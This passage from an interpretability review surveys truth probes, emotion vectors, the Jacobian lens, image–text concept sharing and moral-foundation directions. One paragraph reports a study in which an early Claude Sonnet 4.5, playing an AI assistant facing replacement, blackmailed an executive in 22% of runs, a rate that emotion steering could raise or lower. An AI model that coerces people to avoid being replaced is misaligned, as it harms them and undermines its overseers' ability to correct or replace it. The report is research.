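They then added a truth direction to the output of layer 15 and checked whether the difference grew. Domain-specific directions increased it by 0.05 on average, which made the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one, mostly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction reduced it by 0.07, which made the correct answer about 7% less likely relative to the wrong one. It made both answers more likely, but increased the wrong answer's probability more.

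This is the strongest evidence against a common core of any finding on truth. A direction can be readable in every domain without the model relying on it.

Ying and colleagues suggest two explanations. The general direction may mix factual truth with sycophancy, which doesn't help on factual questions. This fits the finding that the sycophancy direction did more harm than the general one. Alternatively, the general direction may be just a sum of specific directions, and only the specific directions affect the output. The second explanation seems incomplete, because a sum of helpful directions should normally help too. It works only if harmful directions, such as the sycophancy direction, outweigh the rest, which makes it similar to the first explanation.

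The effects were also small and rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one. They were measured in one model, and the test was better suited to the specific directions, many of which came from factual datasets. It is still unknown whether the general direction matters when a model is under pressure to lie.

### Where truth probes stop working

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found failures even when the subject stayed the same. They wrote statements about which cities are in which countries and made them gradually harder, from "The city of Paris is in France" to statements that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. They did the same with sums of one, two or three operations. In the main experiments, they trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

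The results depended heavily on the layer. From layer 4 onward, a probe trained on the simplest statements was nearly perfect on new ones of the same kind. But until layer 10 it ranked negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", almost exactly backwards, with false ones above true ones. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. Looking at only one early layer would have led a researcher to conclude that the model represents truth separately for affirmative and negated statements.

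Task difficulty also affected how well probes generalized. At layer 25, the simplest probe handled negated statements and pairs of facts, but not counting over five cities. A probe trained on counting over two cities scored 0.57 on the five-city version, while a probe trained on the five-city version itself scored 0.82. The model therefore did represent the information, but along a direction that training on the two-city task did not find. The results for three-step sums are harder to interpret because even probes trained on them did poorly. The model may not have computed whether the sums were correct.

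Poulis and colleagues also put a question such as "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple facts, probes trained with the question had directions almost perpendicular to those of probes trained without it. The similarity measure was the ordinary cosine, which can be misleading for the reasons above, but some probes also transferred badly between the two prompts. But adding the question sometimes improved transfer between tasks. A probe trained on two-step sums scored 0.96 on simple facts with the question, but was weak on them without it. The amount of sharing researchers find therefore depends partly on the task given in the prompt.

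The harder statements were also longer, and Poulis and colleagues could not fully separate length from difficulty. Their models had at most about 9 billion parameters.

Successful transfer can be misleading too. *Rift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for a lie probe in all six transfers between geography, science and history, but the lies shared a template, and the probe may have detected the template. A second classifier trained on the wording alone can help check for this. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) used one to check earlier truth probes by Marks and Tegmark. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the wording classifier scored 0.49, about chance, while the probes for two Llama models both scored 0.97, so shared wording can't explain their result. In the same data, though, a probe trained on "larger than" statements scored just 0.07 on "smaller than"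 statements in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in the 70-billion-parameter one.

Like truth, grammaticality has both general and specific representations. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that probes for whether a sentence is grammatical carry over from one grammatical phenomenon to others. Probes trained and tested on the same phenomenon were still more accurate, by about 14% at the word that determines whether the sentence is correct and 7% at the end of the sentence.

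### Emotion vectors that change behaviour

Despite the weak steering result for truth, work on emotions suggests that general directions are useful for more than reading a model. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) extracts vectors for 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and shows that they affect the model's behavior.

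The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. For each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text. Using many topics serves the same purpose as averaging over contexts in the core-and-offset example. With 100 independent offsets, the cosine between the average and the core would be 0.99.

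The vectors also worked on text unlike the stories. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol, and only the number of milligrams varied between versions of the message. The vector for "terrified" was more active for 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg, mostly in the later layers, so it must have tracked what the number meant in context.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested for effects on behaviour by asking the model to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They turned the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high, and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low.

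They then added emotion vectors at the words describing half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the Elo scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had a 50% chance of being chosen would then have about a 77% or 15% chance, respectively. Across 35 emotions, the size of the effect correlated strongly with how well the vector had predicted the model's preferences without steering (r = 0.85).

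The same vectors, which were taken from stories about fictional characters, also affected how often the model chose blackmail when acting as an AI assistant. In a fictional test, an AI assistant at a company learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs of one scenario. Steering towards "desperate" made blackmail more common across the test scenarios, and steering towards "calm" made it less common.

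The preference test is much better evidence for a general representation with causal effects than anything in the truth experiments, but the two aren't directly comparable. The intervention in the preference test was strong, with added vectors half as long as a typical activation, and preferences may be easier to shift than factual answers. Sofroniew and colleagues also added the vectors at the words for the activities, so the steering may have changed how the model represented an activity as well as how much the model favoured it.

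Emotions also have specific representations. In dialogues, the vector for an emotion in the current speaker was nearly perpendicular to the vector for the same emotion in the other person. It made little difference whether the speaker was the user, the assistant or a character called "Person 1". Yet the two sets of vectors had almost the same structure, so if fear was close to anxiety and far from joy in one set, it was in the other too. Comparing single vectors can therefore miss that two contexts share the same relations between emotions.

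One failed experiment shows the risk of joint training. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction that tracks a character's emotion even when the character hides it or talks about something else. They trained one probe on five kinds of dialogue. On new examples of the same kinds, it picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% by chance. But the passages from ordinary documents that activated it most contained little recognisable emotion. The researchers suspect the probe had learned quirks of its training data.

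### The Jacobian lens

Emotion vectors and truth probes require a separate labelled dataset for each concept. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary, and used it to test whether one representation can serve many tasks. Most experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

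The logit lens assumes that a concept has the same direction in the middle layers as in the last one. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, drops this assumption. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. For layer $\ell$, Gurnee and colleagues compute

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

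Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's vector at the same or a later position. They average over positions and 1,000 prompts, so that $J_\ell$ reflects what a direction usually does and not what it does in a single text. The lens then scores every token:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

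where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the last vector into token scores, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $J_\ell$ left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

Suppose a middle layer represents "spider" as (1, 0), while the output vector for the word "spider" is (0, 1). The logit lens gives the word a score of 0. If the later layers on average move the first coordinate into the second, $J_\ell$ turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the score after applying $J_\ell$ is 1.

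Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction that makes the model more likely to produce a certain token, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of all combinations of a small number of these directions, usually at most 25. J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the activations.

### One edit, many answers

To test whether different tasks use the same representation, Gurnee and colleagues took prompts about France and swapped the activation's components along the J-lens directions for "France" and "China", leaving the rest unchanged. The same edit made the model answer with China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that this points to a single shared representation, because if each question used a different one, the edit could have changed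 at most one answer.

That is a good argument against completely separate copies, but the edit often failed. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, it made the intended answer the most likely one in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens may have the wrong direction for them.

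A small part of a concept's representation can have a large effect on a model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors from prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part made up 6–7% of the vector's variance. When the model had to name something it had chosen, such as a sport, swapping this part for another item's put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5% of trials.

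In the core-and-offset example, the core makes up 36% of each vector's squared length. If the vectors for two contexts shared only a part as small as the J-space part, their cosine would be about 0.07, and most researchers would call the vectors unrelated. Later layers could still use the shared part to answer questions about either context.

Other tasks don't use the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the text.

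So the model has at least two representations of the passage's language, a general one for answering questions and another for routine writing. The truth experiments found general and specific directions for different subjects, but here the model has both kinds of representation for a single fact, and the task determines which one it uses. A model could therefore answer questions about a concept correctly using one representation while its routine behaviour depends on another.

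### Outside reviews and the limits of single words

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare the J-space with the brain's "global workspace", which in their theory makes selected information available to many brain processes at once. They agree that using one representation in many computations fits the theory. They also point out differences, for example that the brain's workspace depends on signals travelling back and forth between regions, which largely doesn't happen in a language model. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired the paper, so they are well placed to judge the comparison but not neutral about the theory.

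Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the results on an open Qwen model. He finds the evidence for a shared working memory strong, but considers the J-lens a rough approximation that will miss some concepts and wrongly report others. He also suggests a simpler explanation for some of the swaps. The direction for "France" might already contain part of "Paris", in which case swapping the country would partly swap the answer too. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in Sonnet 4.5 and found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which counts against the explanation. In some of Nanda's Qwen prompts, however, the two kinds of swap worked about equally well.

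The lens is also limited to concepts with single-token names. "Prompt injection", for example, appears only as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the method to longer names. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the readings are noisy in early layers. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), some of what the lens shows is just the model's prediction of the next few words.

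A word with several senses causes the opposite problem, because the lens has only one direction for each token. If "consent" ranks high in both a medical and a political text, the model may be representing a shared concept, or it may only be about to output the same word in both.

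## Whether images and words share the same representations

A photograph of a dog contains no letters, so if it activates the same representation as the word "dog", spelling can't be the reason. Pictures are therefore a good test of whether a model has a concept or only a word. One question is whether a single model that takes both pictures and text represents a pictured dog and the word "dog" in the same way. Developers train such models on pictures paired with words, so the training may have rewarded any sharing directly. A separate question is whether a vision model and a language model that have never been connected develop similar representations. Any similarity between them would have to come from the world that pictures and text both describe.

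### Neurons for a face and a name

OpenAI's CLIP, released in January 2021, has one network that converts images to vectors and another that converts text to vectors. Training on captioned pictures moves each picture's vector towards the vector for its own caption and away from those for other captions. Two months later, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) reported that some of CLIP's neurons respond to photographs of a particular person, drawings of that person and the person's written name.

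The idea that a single neuron can respond to both pictures and words came from neuroscience. Bau Lab's course notes, *Neuron Interpretation*, describe a 2005 study of a neuron in the human hippocampus that fired for pictures of Halle Berry as Catwoman, drawings of her and the text "Halle Berry", but not for other famous actors. OpenAI's announcement, *multimodal neurons*, compares this cell with a Spider-Man neuron in CLIP.

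The Spider-Man neuron is in the last layer of the image network, which receives a written name as a picture of letters. The neuron shows that a vision model can connect a costume with a written name, but not that the text network represents Spider-Man in the same way. The latents in Claude 3 Sonnet are better evidence that images and text share representations, because they responded to images even though their SAE was trained only on text.

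### The gap between pictures and captions

CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the space, even though its training seems designed to put a picture and its caption in the same place. Liang and colleagues described this modality gap in 2022. Papadimitriou and colleagues later found a related pattern, the modality split, in SAEs trained on such vectors, where different latents are active for the same concept in pictures and in text.

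A model can have a large gap between pictures and text and still match pictures to captions. Suppose the space has one dimension for dogs, one for cats and one that is 1 for pictures and −1 for text. A dog photo is (1, 0, 1), a cat photo is (0, 1, 1), and the captions "dog" and "cat" are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). The dog photo has a cosine of 0.5 with the cat photo, 0 with its own caption and −0.5 with the wrong caption. It is closer to the cat photo than to its own caption, but still closer to its own caption than to the wrong one. CLIP's training compares pictures only with captions, so removing the third dimension would do little to reduce its loss.

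If the gap were always a constant like this, it would not depend on the concept, and we could subtract the third dimension to give "dog" one direction for both images and words. Lee and colleagues argue in *Same Concept, Different Directions* that the concepts' own directions also differ between images and words.

The two baseball latents in CLIP had a cosine distance of 0.42, and a matched pair for policemen had a distance of 0.50. Lee and colleagues measured such distances in CLIP and three similar models. More strongly correlated pairs tended to be closer together, but even for pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8, the distances did not cluster near zero.

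To explain the modality split, they assume that a picture **x** and its caption **y** contain the same concepts at the same strengths $z_i$, but that concept *i* has the direction $\phi_i$ in pictures and $\psi_i$ in text:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i z_i \phi_i, \qquad \mathbf{y} = \sum_i z_i \psi_i$$

The proof uses an idealised SAE that activates one latent per input, and it assumes concepts are so rare that an input hardly ever contains two. Nearly every input is then a multiple of a single $\phi_i$ or $\psi_i$, and *n* concepts give 2*n* directions. An SAE with at least 2*n* latents can assign a latent to each direction and reconstruct these inputs exactly.

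A shared latent for the two baseball directions would have to be a compromise. The best choice lies halfway between them. If $\rho$ is the cosine between the two directions, the share of the squared length that this latent misses is

$$1 - \cos^2\left(\tfrac{\theta}{2}\right) = \frac{1-\rho}{2}, \qquad \text{where } \cos\theta = \rho$$

For baseball, $\rho$ is 0.58, so a shared latent would miss 21% in each modality. Training that rewards only good reconstruction therefore produces two latents whenever the dictionary is large enough. With fewer than 2*n* latents, some directions have to share a latent, and the SAE groups them mainly by angle. It could merge baseball pictures with softball pictures instead of with the word "baseball".

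The proof assumes that the directions differ, so the evidence for a real difference has to come from the measurements. These compare two separately trained SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose found that even SAEs trained on the same data often learn different latents. Part of the 0.42 could therefore be noise. A useful baseline would be the distance between matched latents of two SAEs trained on the same pictures.

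The result is also compatible with a common core plus an offset for each modality. A cosine of 0.58 would then mean that the core makes up 58% of each baseball direction's squared length.

### What counts as a shared concept

Other researchers see the modality split as a fault in the dictionary and change the SAE's training to reduce it. Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, treat a concept as shared if the same latent is active on a picture and on its caption. If latent *j* has activation $z_j$ on the picture and $w_j$ on the caption, their penalty is

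$$\sum_j \sqrt{z_j^2 + w_j^2}$$

One latent with an activation of 1 on both a picture and its caption incurs a penalty of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, while two separate latents incur a penalty of 2. Kaushik and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary split by modality can be replaced by one in which every picture shares an active latent with its caption. But the new dictionary may need an extra latent for each captioned picture, and the proof doesn't establish that the shared latents correspond to concepts.

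In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) assume instead that a shared concept has the same energy (average squared activation) in pictures and in text. Equal energy isn't enough to show that a concept is shared, since a latent could respond equally strongly to blue pictures and to legal text. Their training term is stricter because it rewards similar activations on matching pictures and captions.

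Dhimoïla and colleagues tested this on CLIP and five similar models. In CLIP without the new term, the latents active in both modalities accounted for about a third as much of the picture–caption alignment as the single-modality latents did. With the term, they accounted for over four times as much. The ratio also rose in the other models, by a factor of 1.6 to 4. A few strong single-modality latents behaved almost like constants. Removing the single-modality latents nearly closed the modality gap without making it harder to find the right caption.

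This suggests that the gap is mostly separate from the concepts, as in the dog and cat example. That seems to conflict with the baseball result, but the aligned SAE left about 16% of the variance in CLIP's vectors unexplained, and small differences between the picture and text versions of a concept could be in the unexplained part.

Lee and colleagues object that both training terms can achieve alignment only by merging directions that really differ. In their idealised setting, a weak term changes nothing, and a stronger one replaces both directions with the one halfway between. With the equal-energy term, this happens once its weight exceeds

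$$\frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}$$

which is about 0.53 for baseball. Dhimoïla and colleagues used a weight of roughly 0.0001. The two settings aren't identical, but such a small weight probably does little more than choose between dictionaries that reconstruct the data almost equally well.

Lee and colleagues' own solution is to keep separate SAEs for pictures and text and match their latents, counting two latents as one concept if they occur together, whatever their directions. When they used the latents to find the caption of a photograph, the right caption came first 16.0% of the time, compared with 7.1% with the group-sparse penalty and 4.7% with the equal-energy term. The group-sparse SAE was slightly better at classifying pictures, though. Useful matching therefore doesn't require a common direction, which is a reason not to treat direction as the test of a shared concept.

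All these experiments used models with separate networks for pictures and text, but chat models that accept images usually pass picture patches and words through the same layers. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained SAEs on one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They had other models describe the image regions and text passages that activated each latent, then judge whether the descriptions agreed. Ordinary SAEs often produced latents that combined, for example, a park bench with the grass around it, so the researchers added a training term that encourages a latent to cover a whole visual region. The term applied only to pictures, yet it raised the share of latents with matching descriptions by 4.3% in one layer. Some of the apparent mismatch between pictures and words may therefore come from badly separated visual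 latents.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Models that have never seen pictures and words together can be used to test whether shared representations arise when training doesn't directly reward them. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. They named the hypothesis after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. Their evidence was that larger vision and language models match more closely in which things they represent as similar.

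Their measure doesn't require a map between the two models. It takes *n* captioned pictures, gives the pictures to the vision model and the captions to the language model, and finds the *k* nearest neighbours of each item in each model. The score for item *i* is the share of neighbours that match:

$$s_i = \frac{|N_k^{\text{picture}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

If a lighthouse photo and its caption have two of their ten nearest neighbours in common, the score is 0.2. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia and *k* = 10, so choosing neighbours at random would give a score of about 0.01.

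Raw similarity scores can be misleading. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) used a different measure, CKA, which compares two models' tables of similarities between all inputs. Language models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, while trained ones had 0.612. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected for such effects by shuffling the pairs and checking how high the scores went by chance. After this correction, the trend towards more agreement in larger models largely disappeared for measures such as CKA, but remained for measures based on nearest neighbours.

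### Does the agreement survive a harder test?

Two models can agree on nearest neighbours because a small collection offers few alternatives. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. Among millions, the nearest neighbour in a vision model may be a different car in the same pose, while in a language model it may be a caption about the same make of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by searching much larger collections. With *k* still at 10, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million.

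A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement in the same test, so the larger collection alone can't explain the fall. When Koepke and colleagues set *k* to 1% of the collection's size, the agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently.

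One of their results fits this conclusion less well. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, they compared how models rank the distances between pictures. Over the whole collection, agreement between vision and language models was 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. Within single classes, where the details should matter most, it was 77–85%. So it's not clear that the disagreement is concentrated in fine detail.

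They also gave the language models longer descriptions of the pictures, in case short captions had left out too much. Agreement improved until the descriptions reached 100–250 words and then levelled off below the agreement between two vision models. Missing information therefore explains only part of the difference.

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer followed the trend Huh and colleagues had reported, in which models that score better on tests of knowledge and reasoning agree more with a vision model. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this to the captions. The correlation between a language model's score on the knowledge test MMLU and its agreement with a vision model was 0.46 on the short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on detailed captions written by people.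 It was still 0.59 when they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so length can't be the main reason for the difference.

This supports the trend but doesn't answer the objection about larger collections, because Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours. The two studies are compatible if better language models agree more with vision models only on broad similarities. Agreement with vision models was also unrelated to scores on mathematics problems, where knowing how the visible world is organised helps less.

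For scale, Herbst and colleagues reported that separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3 on good captions, compared with around 0.5 for two models of the same modality. CLIP's image and text networks scored lower than the best separately trained pairs, although OpenAI trained them together, so joint training alone doesn't guarantee that a model's pictures and words have the same neighbours. A newer model designed for searching both pictures and text scored higher than CLIP.

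### Differences that are already in the data

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that larger models won't close the gap between vision and text representations, because pictures and text contain different information and even perfect models of each should disagree. Two captions about a small bird on a branch had a cosine similarity of 0.97 in a text model, but their photographs had a similarity of −0.06 in a vision model. Two photographs of city buildings had a similarity of 0.96, while their captions had 0.44. Such large mismatches are rare, at about 2% of pairs in the collection they used. On average, though, the similarities differed about three times as much between a vision model and a text model as between two models of the same modality.

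Gideoni and colleagues then asked whether any linear map could turn picture vectors into text vectors. An exact map exists only if every linear relation in the picture space also holds in the text space. For example, if the picture vector for "zebra" is the sum of those for "horse" and "stripes", the same must be true of the text vectors. They tested such relations with public-domain and openly licensed pictures for 746 concepts and 15,455 analogies, such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". Text models had the right answer among their ten best guesses more than 75% of the time, while every vision model was below 45%. They attribute the gap mainly to abstract concepts and to places such as countries, which are hard to capture in a picture.

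The theorem is weaker support than it seems, because these relations hold only approximately in real models. If 746 concept vectors are linearly independent, which is possible in any space with at least 746 dimensions, there is an exact linear map from them to any other vectors. That map may be useless for new concepts, so the important test is whether a map that works for some concepts also works for others.

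Gideoni and colleagues connected a vision model to a language model in the LLaVA design and trained the combined model on captioned pictures, from which they had removed every example of certain concepts. Each model had already learned these concepts separately. The combined model named them in only 21.5% of test pictures, compared with 87.3% when the training included them.

The 21.5% probably understates what carries over, because the test counted an answer as correct only if it contained the concept's name. For one picture of a pizza, the model described a large, round pie with a crust and a filling, which is more a failure to find the word than to understand the picture. But it also called an umbrella a colourful kite, which is a real mistake. Gideoni and colleagues reject only the strong version of the hypothesis, that representations become equivalent, and accept that partial agreement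 is likely.

### Neighbours, distances and rotations

Two models could agree on which items are close together without agreeing on how close they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) examined these two kinds of agreement separately in 204 pairs of vision and language models. Besides nearest neighbours, it compared each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. Agreement on both neighbours and trees generally rose with model size, even after a correction for chance.

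They take the tree as evidence that the agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods. But the tree includes every item's link to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links. The near-perfect correlation between the two measures (0.97) is therefore less surprising than it looks.

To bring in distances, You and colleagues gave each link that both models share a weight. If the models put the two items at normalised distances $D_X$ and $D_Y$, the weight is

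$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

A smaller $\tau$ is a stricter test. This table shows the weight for a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other, and how much of the original agreement was left on average:

| $\tau$ | Weight for a 10% difference | Nearest neighbours | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
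| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores have to fall as the test gets stricter, so the percentages alone are weak evidence. It is more important that the advantage of larger models also shrank. As models get larger, they become more similar in which concepts they represent as related, but much less so in the exact distances between them. A concept could therefore have the same neighbours in two models but be at different distances from them.

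These studies compare models' representations but not the effects of those representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested these effects using the Jacobian lens, which gives each word a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that word. They looked for a rotation, a map that keeps all lengths and angles, between the word directions of two models. A perfect rotation exists only if the word directions have the same angles and relative lengths in both models.

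In one experiment, researchers used 1,446 words to fit a rotation between the representations in Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text, and those in the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL-2B. They then took the difference between Llama's vectors for "elephant" and "dog", which were not among those words, rotated it, and added it to Qwen3-VL's representation of a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL reported an elephant. When they changed the representation of only one half of a picture with two dogs, the model named the new object in that half in 92% of tests across several language models and pairs of objects.

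This is much stronger evidence than a similarity score, because a direction learned from text changed another model's descriptions of pictures. But Qwen3-VL was trained on captioned pictures, so words may already have shaped its visual directions. Part of the effect also doesn't require a language model. On whole pictures, simple word vectors based on which words occur together worked 51% of the time, compared with 87% for the language models' directions.

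Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 image classifiers trained without text. Adding a rotated word direction multiplied the odds of the matching class about twentyfold relative to the others. On a logarithmic scale, that was only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction, and about two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes. Adding the direction for "elephant", for example, would also raise the odds of similar animals.

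Even these classifiers depended partly on language, because people had sorted their training pictures into classes with names such as "zebra". Vision models trained without such labels or captions matched the language models on neighbours but not on how concepts affect the output. The second kind of match may therefore require training that already divides pictures roughly as words do.

### Concepts that cannot be pictured

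Almost all the good matches involve things with a typical appearance, such as baseballs and elephants, whereas consent has no typical appearance. A photograph of a patient signing a form can look the same whether the patient understood the form or signed it under pressure. Koepke and colleagues point out that text can express abstraction and negation in ways that pictures can't. Both matter for consent, which often depends on what someone did not know or did not agree to.

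Some abstract concepts have reliable visual signs. Liao and colleagues group "happy" with concepts that a model can find in specific parts of a picture, in this case a facial expression. The signs of consent, such as a signature, a nod or a handshake, are less reliable and differ between settings. A latent that responds both to these pictures and to the word "consent" might represent agreement, but it might also represent paperwork and polite gestures. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a similar objection to the Platonic hypothesis, arguing that similar internal structures don't by themselves show that two models represent the same thing. To tell agreement from paperwork, researchers would need pictures that show one without the other, such as a signed form next to a visible threat.

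A multimodal model may not need a visual representation of consent. It could recognise a form, a pen and a hospital bed, and then infer consent in its language layers, much as it would from a written description. Pictures and text would then share the concept because the model uses its text concept for both. A rule about consent could therefore apply to pictures, but only if the model detects the relevant details and connects them with the concept. The pizza and umbrella experiment shows that this connection can fail even when both halves of a model represent the concept. Failure is probably more likely for consent, because few captions mention whether the people in a photograph agreed to what is happening.

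## Whether moral concepts carry across languages

Most of the evidence that models share concepts between languages concerns things like lemons, landmarks and the past tense. Speakers of different languages agree about what a lemon is, but they may disagree about what loyalty demands. A model could therefore share "lemon" between English and Chinese but represent loyalty differently in each. Values are also harder to measure, because a researcher looking for a representation of fairness may find only a representation of what people approve of.

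### One moral sense or several

Psychologists disagree about whether morality is a single thing, even within one mind. According to Moral Foundations Theory, moral judgment draws on several innate foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. The "individualising" foundations (care, fairness and liberty) protect individuals, while the "binding" foundations (loyalty, authority and sanctity) hold groups together. The rival Theory of Dyadic Morality reduces them all to perceived harm.

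Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the foundations in seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each before and after chat training. They used about 200 one-sentence scenarios per foundation, such as a man snickering at a cancer patient's bald head. As a control, they used scenarios about breaches of social convention. The direction for foundation *f* is a difference between average activations:

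$$v_f = \bar{h}_f - \bar{h}_{\text{convention}}$$

Yu and colleagues then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. In all seven base models, posts about a foundation tended to lie further along its direction than comparison posts, so the models acquire these distinctions before chat training. They call the directions highly separable, but the AUROC scores are modest. Chance is 0.5, and the median across base models was 0.61 for authority, the best-separated foundation, and 0.56 for loyalty. Even these figures come from the layers where the separation was largest.

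Yu and colleagues also looked for the SAE latents closest to each direction. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, some care latents responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress, while authority latents covered government rules and job hierarchies. This result fits fragmentation and the coexistence view equally well, because the researchers chose latents that point partly the same way. Some matches were odd, such as an authority latent that responded to titles like "assistant professor" and a care latent in a Qwen model that responded to descriptions of low-calorie food. The directions seem to include things that merely appear alongside a value in text.

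Adding the directions also shifted the models' scores on a moral questionnaire the expected way in nearly every case. In four models with available sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a direction combining ten SAE latents had a stronger effect than the full direction in 17 of 20 cases.

### A shared part that the comparison can create

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a probe for each of six moral foundations on three OLMo models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, matched for length, structure and topic. In a middle layer of the smallest model, the average cosine between two foundations' directions was 0.26, which suggests that the foundations are clearly distinct but have something in common.

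Such a common part can be an artifact. Suppose six unrelated concepts have perpendicular vectors $a_1, \dots, a_6$ of length 1, and a researcher subtracts the same neutral vector $b$, also of length 1 and perpendicular to them, from each. The cosine between any two differences is then

$$\frac{(a_i - b)\cdot(a_j - b)}{\|a_i - b\|\,\|a_j - b\|} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Reblitz-Richardson found almost exactly this effect with six non-moral concepts, including tense and topic. Their directions had an average cosine of 0.53 when all six concepts were compared with the same pool of neutral sentences, but only 0.013 when each had its own matched neutral sentences, as the moral foundations did. The 0.26 for morality is therefore unlikely to come from the comparison with neutral text. Yu and colleagues' directions are more likely to have this problem, because all five were computed by subtracting the same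 average for breaches of convention.

The common part could still be emotional charge, because moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones. One of the non-moral concepts was sentiment, but a single emotional concept can't show whether several would share a direction. Reblitz-Richardson identified the missing control, a set of emotional but non-moral sentences with matched neutral ones, but did not run it.

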